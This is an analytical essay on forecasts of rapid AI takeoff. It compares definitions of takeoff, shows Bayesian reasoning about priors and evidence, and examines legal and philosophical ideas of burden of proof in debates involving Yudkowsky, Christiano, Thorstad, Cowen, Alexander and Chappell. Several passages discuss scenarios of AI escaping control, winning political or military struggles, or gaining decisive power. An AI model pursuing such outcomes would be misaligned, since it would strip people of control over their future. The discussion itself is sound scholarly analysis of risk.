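# The burden of proof for forecasts of rapid AI takeoff, and the role of shared assumptions

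## What does a forecast of rapid AI takeoff claim?

In debates about AI, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A *rapid* takeoff lasts months, or a few years at most. Most people who forecast one expect AI systems to take over the work of AI research, so that each generation of systems helps produce the next one sooner. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about takeoff for decades, and they have often misunderstood one another because they used the same terms for quite different predictions.

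The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) reproduces in full his widely quoted version from 1965, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

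Good gave no timetable. His definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but it doesn't specify how long that would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine that outclasses its designers might still need longer to build its successor than they needed to build it. The passage is consistent with an explosion that takes an afternoon or one that takes a century. Good also started with a machine already far more capable than people, so he didn't cover the period before that, which is the subject of a lot of the later disagreement.

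Today *intelligence explosion* usually means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. People in older debates called it "foom".

### Speed, jumps and leads

People often mix up three questions about takeoff: how long it lasts, whether there is a *discontinuity* (a jump well above the earlier trend on some stated measure), and whether a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else. The entry *AI takeoff* on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, defines a "hard takeoff" as an expansion within minutes, days or months that is fast, abrupt and local. The term combines answers to all three questions, so a reader who accepts the speed can easily end up accepting the rest.

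AI takeoff can be rapid even if progress is continuous. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted a continuous takeoff with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

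Whether there is a jump also depends on the measure used, so a forecast of a discontinuity is incomplete until the forecaster names one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about it in a third-tier journal, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

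Whether one project pulls ahead depends partly on speed, because a lead of some months is worth the progress made in those months. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the present rate. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and writes at Planned Obsolescence, reasons that a country could probably impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI became a centuries-long lead in weapons technology. But rivals can copy the leader. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also note that the spread of capabilities could help keep power in check. So a forecast of rapid takeoff doesn't by itself imply that one project will dominate.

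The best-known positions combine these answers in different ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a very fast takeoff with a real jump, and thinks one system could end up beyond anyone's control. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors and no single moment when it happened. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the standard case for *gradualism*, the view that a slightly weaker AI that already changes the world will come before each very powerful one. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects enormous changes within years, so the dispute is among people who all think AI will transform the world. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is more sceptical, and argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth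 assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, has criticised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on a rapid takeoff.

Christiano called the gradualist view "slow takeoff", a label that has caused a good deal of trouble. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a later forum post, argues that "slow" here means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff might take less calendar time. Christiano had similarly said that if weaker systems matter more, AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. In their written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that people with slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact later, counting from the present rather than from the arrival of superintelligence. Both points seem right, because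 they measure time from different starting points.

### Four definitions

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) started a catalogue of the definitions in use, because when Barnett asked people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant, it was often not what he had thought. Four definitions matter most for judging what a forecaster has to show.

Bostrom's definition is the simplest because it measures only the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). Most of what people now call rapid takeoff is "moderate" on this scale. A critic who finds the minutes-to-days version absurd may be right, but has not addressed a takeoff that lasts eighteen months.

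The "singularity hypothesis" that Thorstad criticizes says that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. By the end of that period, the machines are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most defenders have therefore assumed *hyperbolic* growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In the model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

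In that definition, "discontinuity" means a break in human history, after which artificial agents control human destiny. Either smooth growth or a sudden jump could bring that about. The definition also sets a very high endpoint. Thorstad cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A forecaster can expect AI to surpass every human expert within a year or two without claiming that it will reach that level.

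Christiano's test uses world output, which statisticians already measure, instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of roughly 19% a year, far above any rate in the modern record, so a slow takeoff would come with several years of obvious warning. The test checks for that warning and puts no limit on how long takeoff lasts.

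The most recent of the four comes from Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. At ten times the field's recent pace, for example, a year's progress would take about five weeks. They add in a note that defining the concept precisely is tricky and remains future work, which is fair, since there is no agreed unit for "a year of AI progress".

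| Definition | What it tracks | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: fast takeoff | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | The whole passage takes minutes, hours or days |
| Thorstad: singularity hypothesis | General intelligence of self-improving AI | Growth keeps accelerating until AI is, quickly, orders of magnitude above the average human |
| Christiano: fast takeoff | World economic output | Output doubles in one year with no complete four-year doubling before it |
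| Chan and colleagues: intelligence explosion | Pace of AI progress | Advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less |

The table runs only roughly from the strongest claim to the weakest, because the four definitions concern different things. An intelligence explosion in the last sense could happen entirely inside a few companies' data centres while world output barely moved. Cotra describes the classic fast view this way: AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the view that Cotra labels "slow", AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chipmaking, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect neither, and think automated research will modestly speed up progress or merely keep growth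 going at its old rate.

An example from the LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how the same takeoff can be called both slow and fast. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, the total goes from 200 to 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that year began, AI output was 100/81, and the total was about 101. Over those four years the total grew to 200, just under double, and any ordinary growth in human output would make it a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

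In this scenario, AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years, which wouldn't feel slow to anyone living through it. Three years after matching human output, AI produces 27 times as much as all the people in the world. If output is any guide to ability, this takeoff is rapid in the ordinary sense of taking a few years at most, but "moderate" by Bostrom's definition.

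If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the takeoff becomes "fast" by Christiano's test. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125, which takes the total from 112.5 to 225. In the four years before that, AI has added only an eighth to the economy, so there is no earlier doubling. In this simple model, the dividing line is growth of about threefold a year.

Yudkowsky's forecast fails the slow test for a different reason. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano exchange, he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies, with no boom in between. He thought regulation and other delays would keep weaker systems from showing up in the economic figures at all, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when design time is no longer the main obstacle. If he is right, steady growth in world output is only weak evidence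 that no takeoff is coming. This belief is also convenient for a forecaster, because it removes one of the few public measurements that could count against the forecast early.

### Priors, evidence and past cases

Few people in this debate are certain that fast takeoff will or won't happen. Astral Codex Ten reported that even Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave it about one chance in three. Arguments over such probabilities use a few terms from probability theory.

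A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability of rapid takeoff and another starts with 20%, and they agree that a new result is five times more probable if a rapid takeoff is coming than if it isn't. The first person's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or just under 5%. The second person's go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. They agree on the strength of the evidence, but only the second person now thinks rapid takeoff is more likely than not. The first person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

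This is why much of the dispute is about starting points. Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, and defines an extraordinary claim in a footnote as one with a low prior probability. Someone who thinks the hypothesis has a moderate prior can accept Thorstad's rule about extraordinary claims but deny that it applies.

One common way to get a prior is to pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the current one, and see how often the event in question happened among them. Choosing the class is difficult because AI is an invention but might also be an economic revolution or the next step in the evolution of intelligence, and these classes suggest different speeds. When each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits it, the dispute is called "reference class tennis".

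Forecasting from past cases in this way is called taking the *outside view*. The *inside view* starts from how the process being forecast works. A family planning a new kitchen can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, or they can add up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiles. The sum usually leaves out unexpected problems, and the neighbours' experience helps only to the extent that the kitchens are alike. For takeoff, the inside view means estimating how much AI speeds up research, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how long experiments take. Yudkowsky has argued for the inside view because he thinks the available analogies contradict one another. Alexander notes in his post that Yudkowsky nonetheless kept returning to one analogy, the leap from chimpanzees to humans.

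## What is a burden of proof, and who carries it here?

A burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim before anyone else needs to accept it or act on it. When two people disagree about takeoff because they started from different priors, each tends to say that the other carries this burden. For centuries, courts have had to decide who carries it, and lawyers divide it into parts that people arguing about AI usually treat as one.

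### Burdens in court and outside it

Prakken and Sartor describe the burdens of production and persuasion in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. A party with the *burden of production* on a point must offer some evidence on it or immediately lose on that point. The standard is low, and lawyers sometimes say that a "scintilla" of evidence is enough. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the judge or jury still has doubts after hearing everything. In a civil case, the party with this burden must show that its claim is more probable than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

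In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence that the accused killed someone and meant to. It doesn't have to anticipate every defence, so an accused who wants to plead self-defence must produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence. Prakken and Sartor also describe a *tactical burden*, which no rule assigns. It falls on whichever side would probably lose if no more evidence were presented, and it can shift between the sides repeatedly.

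Much of the burden-shifting in arguments about takeoff is tactical in this sense. A forecaster publishes a model, a critic finds a weak assumption, and the forecaster has to repair it or accept that the forecast is less well supported. This determines who should respond next, but not what to believe if everybody is still unsure at the end. Outside a courtroom there may be no need for a rule about that, because a judge has to convict or acquit, while a forecaster can give a probability such as 30%.

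A party can also fail to meet its burden without being wrong. Suppose a woman accepts an offer and later claims that she was insane at the time. In a contract case, she has the burden of proving that exception, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, even though nobody has shown that she was sane. Similarly, a critic may be right that forecasters haven't established rapid takeoff, but if the critic then claims that takeoff will be slow, that claim needs its own support.

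The philosopher Douglas Walton applied the idea to ordinary argument. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) treats the burden as the strength of argument one side needs to persuade a reasonable opponent. Walton distinguishes disputes, in which the two sides defend opposite theses and both have something to prove, from a weaker kind of disagreement, in which one side only doubts the other's thesis and so has much less to do.

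It isn't always clear which kind of disagreement people are having. In *No nonsense*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2013) replied to a guest post on his blog in which the mathematician David Sumpter had called "intelligence explosion" arguments nonsense. Häggström took Sumpter to be saying that an explosion is very unlikely, and objected that a probability can be hard to estimate without being small. Sumpter answered in the comments that he had no idea whether it would happen. He meant that the available data gave him no basis for a model, since every model he could think of had too many numbers he couldn't estimate. If that was his view, he was a doubter with a decent reason for his doubt. But "nonsense" is a strong word for that, and it could easily lead readers to think somebody had shown the probability to be low.

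### Presumption

Some people think they don't carry the burden of proof because there is a *presumption* in their favour, meaning that their position stands until somebody gives a good reason against it. The classic account of presumption is by Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century bishop and logician. Walker explains in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof* that Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of existing institutions, people in possession of property, and the innocence of an accused person, and against anything contrary to prevailing opinion. On his account, whoever challenges one of these presumptions has the burden of proof.

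That seems to favour the sceptic about rapid takeoff, since the world has never been through one. But Walker argues that Whately's rules were arbitrary and that he shaped them to protect his own religious beliefs. Whately held that Anglicans needn't defend infant baptism, because it was already the practice. Yet he put the burden on those who defended the authority of church tradition, which was also very old. He also allowed that an Anglican and a Presbyterian each have a presumption in favour of their own church, so the rule can't settle disputes between them.

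In debates about takeoff, an economist may presume that world output will keep growing at a few percent a year, and an AI researcher may presume that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Both presume that an existing trend will continue, but if AI improves for long enough, the two presumptions may not be compatible. Giving the status quo the benefit of the doubt doesn't help until someone specifies which trend is the status quo.

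Whately noticed a drawback to having the presumption on one's side. People who have never needed to defend their faith may have no answer when they meet an objection, and may lose their faith altogether.

Walton lists four things that set the burden of proof at the start of an argument: what each side is trying to prove, the rules of the discussion, how plausible each thesis is initially, and special circumstances such as safety. People often confuse initial plausibility, which concerns what to believe, with safety, which concerns what to do, so we discuss belief first.

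### Burdens as arithmetic

Initial plausibility is the same thing as prior probability. An extraordinary claim, as Thorstad defines it, therefore has a low prior, and the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that such a claim needs evidence with a large likelihood ratio.

A stronger result, with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of rapid takeoff, would move the same two people from 1% to about 17% (odds of 20:99) and from 20% to about 83% (odds of 20:4). The first would say that the forecasters still haven't met their burden, and the second would say that they have met it easily. Arguing about the quality of the result wouldn't settle this, because their disagreement comes from their starting probabilities.

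Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, that allowed for unequal starting points. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the speaker who gained votes won, even if most of the audience still disagreed. Under that rule, the forecaster in the example wins with both listeners, but if only their final beliefs counted, the forecaster would win with just one. A critic can therefore admit that an argument for rapid takeoff is good and still reject its conclusion without contradiction.

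A dispute of this kind arose in January 2026 in the comments on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026), a post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, over whether artificial superintelligence might arrive within a decade. An AI researcher called fergusq considered all possible decades, gave each one far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and demanded extraordinary evidence. Another commenter, David Mathers, started with a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% a decade if spread evenly, and divided that by five to get 0.5% before looking at any detailed arguments. Mathers added that there was little point in listing the evidence because fergusq probably knew nearly all of it already. That seems right, and it's a good sign that they disagreed about priors.

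Chappell answered fergusq that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that already has surprising progress and worried experts than in an arbitrary one. This is a fair reason to raise the prior, but someone who raises it because AI has progressed quickly can't then count the same progress again as support for the conclusion.

This scheme also covers low-quality evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post, advises people without expertise to be strongly sceptical of predictive models that lack academic consensus, and gives as an example *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. A reader who takes this advice gives such a model a likelihood ratio close to 1, so their estimate should stay close to their prior, and distrusting the model is no reason to go below it.

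### Häggström's mirror image

Häggström returned to the subject in 2017 and called the habit of putting the whole burden on the other side "vulgopopperianism", after the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper pointed out that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström's vulgopopperian knows a bit of Popper, likes this asymmetry, and finds one like it in every disagreement. They demand conclusive proof of the hypothesis they dislike, and hold that until someone provides it, everyone may assume the hypothesis they prefer is true.

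The occasion was a seminar by two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, the computational linguist Shalom Lappin and the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi. They had criticised Häggström and Bostrom for taking superintelligence seriously as something that might arrive within a century or so. All three agreed that it was possible in principle, so Häggström set out two hypotheses about whether people could build it:

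- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technological progress won't achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and is within reach by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

Häggström says that Lappin and Dubhashi treated H1 like the claim that all swans are white, as if only a counterexample, an actual superintelligence, could refute it. He says they dismissed any lesser evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". For example, he complains that they merely mentioned a possible complication and then rejected the proposal to scan a human brain and copy its computational structure onto faster hardware.

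He then imagines an opponent with the opposite prejudice, who says that if H2 is false, there must be a reason. Perhaps there is a mathematical proof that nobody can find a superintelligent design except by blindly searching an astronomically large number of candidates. Until someone produces such a proof, the opponent says, H2 stands, and the arguments for H1 show only that it is logically possible. Häggström says this view is exactly as arbitrary as the one he is criticising, and that since nothing favours either hypothesis in advance, both sides should have to give reasons.

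Dubhashi gave his best reply in a later Facebook discussion. Asked whether even a small probability of H2 might deserve attention given the stakes, he said no, and added that he also ignored the tiny chance that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and end the world. It's a good comparison, because nobody can take every imaginable disaster seriously. But Häggström pointed out that physicists had studied the black-hole question. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had given strong reasons to think the collider was safe, including that dense stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays for billions of years. Critics of H2 had no such analysis, only a hunch that the probability was low, and Dubhashi was asking Häggström for evidence while declining to give any.

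Häggström seems right to treat H1 and H2 symmetrically. Each is roughly the negation of the other, each covers a wide range of possible futures, and neither is an obvious default. Symmetric treatment means that anyone who gives either one a probability of 95% has to say why, not that each must get 50%.

The symmetry is less clear for rapid takeoff, which is a more specific claim. For it to happen before 2100, H2 must be true and the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence must take a few years at most. If H2 has a probability of 50%, and the passage is that quick in half of the cases where H2 is true, rapid takeoff has a probability of 25%. Each further detail, such as a takeoff within days or one that leaves a single project in charge, can only lower the probability. So a forecaster who adds details takes on more of the burden, and a critic can point this out without being a vulgopopperian.

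But the extra burden comes from the details of a forecast, and critics can add details too. Suppose both sides accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will arrive by 2100. The transition will then be either fast or slow. A critic who is confident that it will take decades is making a claim about how research works, just as someone who forecasts a rapid takeoff is, so both again carry the same burden of proof.

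### A burden on the economists

People who expect fast change assign burdens too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, objected to measuring takeoff by world economic output. He thinks the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argued that this could easily come before growth speeds up, because an AI might learn to win political or military struggles before it learned to transform an economy, and because new products take years to spread. He said the burden of proof was on anyone who claims that the two events will probably happen at about the same time. They would have to show that the same abilities cause both and that the delays are similar.

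This is partly fair, because "they will come at about the same time" is a more specific claim than "they could come in any order" and needs more support. But Kokotajlo also concluded that the point of no return was reasonably likely to come first, and uncertainty about the order doesn't support that conclusion any more than its opposite.

Kokotajlo argued for his view instead of relying on the burden of proof. He listed nine kinds of scenario in which growth comes too late to be a warning, and he offered a historical precedent: by 1700, Europeans dominated the world's oceans and ruled much of the Americas, long before world output began its steep rise in the nineteenth century. In a courtroom, that would meet the burden of production. It's harder to say how persuasive it should be, because a gradualist could easily list nine scenarios in which growth comes first. The number of scenarios matters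 less than how probable they are, and Kokotajlo himself said that his arguments weren't conclusive.

### "Will", "probably" and "might"

In his exchange with fergusq, Chappell stressed that saying something will happen is very different from saying there is a credible chance of it, by which he meant more than 1%. In the table, "might" means 5%, "probably" means just over 50%, "will" means 95% and "won't" means 1%. The table shows the likelihood ratio a person needs to reach each of these probabilities from three different priors.

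| Claim about rapid takeoff | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 20% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It might happen (5%) | About 5 | None needed | None needed |
| It will probably happen (just over 50%) | Just over 99 | Just over 4 | Just over 1 |
| It will happen (95%) | 1,881 | 76 | 19 |
| It won't happen (1%) | None needed | About 25 against | 99 against |

From any given prior, it takes nineteen times as much evidence to reach "will" as to reach even odds. Evidence that supports "might" can therefore fall far short of supporting "will", which matters for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sceptics tend to forget the bottom row. A person who would have said 20% before looking into the matter, and now says 1%, must have found evidence about 25 times more probable if no rapid takeoff is coming than if one is. If they have found no new evidence, they should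 still say 20%.

Some estimates are far lower than 1%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Chappell's post, guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, and said that he knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. To get to that number from 1%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 against extinction. He could instead start from a far lower prior, and there may be a good case for one, but he would have to make that case, because the absence of models on the other side isn't enough to justify it.

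Sceptics can also offer evidence of their own. *AI risks* (2023), a post on a personal blog, asks the reader to picture a graph of how much trouble AI makes of its own accord against how clever it is. The blogger wrote that the line was still flat, even though computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation, whereas a seagull has a will of its own. This argument is about something observable, so it can turn out to be wrong. It describes the systems of March 2023, and anyone who wants to apply it to later systems has to check whether the line is still flat.

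Claims that something "might" happen carry a light burden of proof, but a single outcome can hardly ever show them to be wrong, as Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in the same comments. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 2% chance within ten years and another gives it 0.002%. If the ten years pass without it, the first person gave that outcome a probability of 98% and the second 99.998%. The outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.02, so neither has any reason to back down. If the first person had said 60%, the factor would still be only about 2.5. To learn much about such forecasters' judgement, we need either many forecasts or some earlier signs that they commit to in advance.

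### Acting before the proof is in

Presumptions can also guide action. In Walton's example, a man picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but it makes sense for him to treat it as loaded and check, even if he doesn't believe it is. Checking takes a few seconds, and a mistake could kill someone. Doctors reason in the same way when they presume an emergency in an unclear case, as long as the downsides of acting are acceptable. Bodlović distinguishes these practical presumptions from cognitive ones, and argues that the two involve different ideas of the burden of proof.

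Philosophers disagree about how burdens of proof work when a group is deciding what to do. Walton (2010) suggested that there is no real burden of proof until somebody starts trying to persuade the others. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, reply that even a person who merely suggests an option must be ready to show that the group can and may take it. A person who recommends the option must also show that the group should take it. If someone suggests at a meeting that a government could pause AI training, it's fair to ask whether a pause is possible, but too early to demand proof that it would be best.

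In practice the burden also depends on who needs whose cooperation. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses what the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called "the risk of nonpersuasion", which is the risk that someone you want to act will have doubts and do nothing. Someone who wants a new law on AI carries this risk, because the law won't pass without a majority. A company that is free to train its next model doesn't have to persuade anybody, which gives it an advantage regardless of who is right.

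### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that the uncertainty about AI is deep enough that it should change how people talk about the risk. He says that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility on this view, but so is every other imaginable future. He also thinks that long chains of argument mislead people, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a changed society might hold together. As a result, people get more pessimistic the longer they think about it.

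The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. As a counterexample, he imagines that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Having no idea what to expect would not reassure anyone.

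Alexander tries three ways of turning Cowen's view into a better argument. Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so we should keep our estimate of the risk near zero unless we have strong reasons to raise it. Alexander answers that this depends on which past cases one counts, and that Cowen hasn't defended a choice. Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander answers that the aliens might be missionaries, scientists or traders, or might have a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread, but that listing more possibilities doesn't make us any safer, because they aren't equally likely and some are far more specific than others.

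The third reading is that we should put the danger at zero because nobody has proved it. But a lack of evidence counts against a claim only if somebody has looked for evidence in the right place. Alexander recalls that in early 2020 some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. In an example of Walton's, by contrast, the FBI investigates a man thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy. It's reasonable to conclude that he probably isn't one, because a thorough search would probably have found something if he were.

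This is a convincing criticism of "all the possibilities are distant". Alexander's claim that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50% is weaker. The same ignorance would give "the aliens kill us" a half if the only alternative is "they don't", but a third if the alternatives are "they help us" and "they ignore us". The answer depends on how we divide up the future, which is also the problem with counting scenarios. Alexander also puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He is right to demand a number and a case for it from Cowen, but in this post he supports his own number only by saying that he has thought about it a lot.

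The charge also misses much of what Cowen said, because he doesn't simply infer that AI will be fine. He argues that the long, calm period most Americans alive today have known is ending whatever happens, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option. In his view, if people hold back, they may get the upheaval without the benefits, and China may take the lead. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. His argument is about what to do, and it could be right even if the risk is substantial.

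Cowen isn't agnostic enough for his own argument. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and delay to favour China. Both are predictions about the longer-term effects of a radical new technology, which he says nobody can make. If he may use rough judgements about the benefits, his opponents may do the same for the harms, and both sides must again compare probabilities.

### Chappell's minimal argument

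Chappell tries to reach a practical conclusion from as few assumptions as possible. He thinks people will eventually build artificial superintelligence, since nothing rules it out in principle and there is no reason to expect politics to prevent it. He argues that we can't be confident it is more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He also argues that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even without sudden jumps in ability, people might gradually lose control of their own future. Since we shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of that size, he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

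This argument doesn't depend on a rapid takeoff, so refuting every forecast of one would not refute it, and accepting it gives a reader no reason to expect one. But it has a gap, because a 1% chance of a technology that we "can't be confident" of surviving does not imply a 1% chance of disaster. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving, the risk would be 0.1%, and someone who doubts that a 1% risk deserves urgent attention will doubt it even more at 0.1%.

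Critics of arguments like this often bring up *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises to use magical powers to save an enormous number of lives in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, he can promise to save a quadrillion people, and the expected number saved is a thousand. Hardly anyone thinks you should pay. An argument that relies entirely on the size of the stakes, however small the probability, must be flawed.

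Chappell's argument isn't a mugging if his 1% is right, since homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. At Grilo's one in ten million, the comparison to a mugging is closer. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 lives over ten years, fewer than die on the world's roads in a day. That loss would be urgent only if one added the value of all future generations, and the argument would then depend mostly on the size of the stakes. So the objection works only for someone who has already established that the probability is tiny.

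Bouchard sharpened the objection by comparing the forecast to Hinduism, which has 1.2 billion followers, including many professors and scientists, and would have very large stakes if it were true. He asked whether everyone should therefore give it a probability above 1%. The comparison works well against anyone who thinks that belief among clever people is enough to justify such a probability. Mathers replied that supernatural beliefs conflict with scientific knowledge, while human-level AI would break no known law, and that some of the world's most innovative companies are trying to build it. Fergusq answered that those companies would say it was close whatever they believed, because their survival depends on it. That is a good reason to discount what they say, but less of a reason to discount their spending on it, although investors have been wrong before.

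### What a 5% risk can justify

Precautions have downsides too, and in the debate about AI some of them are large. In the conversation announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people who worry about AI need a more convincing case, and are too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. An uncertain risk can still justify precautions, so the question is how much to give up to reduce it.

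Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, which makes the expected loss $500 billion. A programme of testing and security that costs $10 billion would cut the risk by a tenth, to 4.5%. It would save $50 billion on average, five times what it costs. A long halt to AI development would cut the risk by half and save $250 billion on average, but it would cost $1 trillion, mostly in lost benefits, so it wouldn't be worth it. Even a measure that removed the risk would be worth only $500 billion.

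The same sums show that the testing programme is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability of the disaster above 1%, and the halt for anyone who puts it above 20%. If the two people who ended up at 17% and 83% had been estimating this disaster, both would fund the tests, but only the second would support the halt. They could agree on the tests without settling who carried the burden of proof.

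These results depend on the inputs, and people dispute each of them. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the halt pays for itself at a 2% risk, so a 5% risk is more than enough. Those who think human extinction is at stake would say that even $100 trillion is far too low, which is why they ask for less evidence before calling for drastic measures. But fergusq argued that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the testing programme cut the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, it would cost $10 billion and save only half a billion. And if Cowen is right that holding back would hand the lead to a less careful rival, a halt might even raise the risk. Evidence about the danger doesn't show that a measure would work, so whoever recommends the measure has to show that separately.

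The speed of takeoff matters when choosing between acting now and waiting. Fergusq quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and many others, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Suppose someone gives the $10 trillion disaster a 30% chance. By their estimate, an immediate halt costs $1 trillion and saves $1.5 trillion on average, a gain of $500 billion. If takeoff is slow enough that a clear warning always comes in time, there are no false alarms, and a late halt works as well as an early one, they can wait and pay for the halt only in the 30% of cases where they need it. The average cost then falls to $300 billion while the saving stays the same, so the gain rises to $1.2 trillion. But if takeoff is so rapid that the warning comes in time in only one case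 in ten, waiting gains them $120 billion, less than halting immediately, so they should act now.

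## Which past cases should set the starting odds?

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary because it requires sustained, accelerating growth. He thinks we should give it a low probability until its defenders provide "many excellent reasons" for it. In his view, it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations weakly support it.

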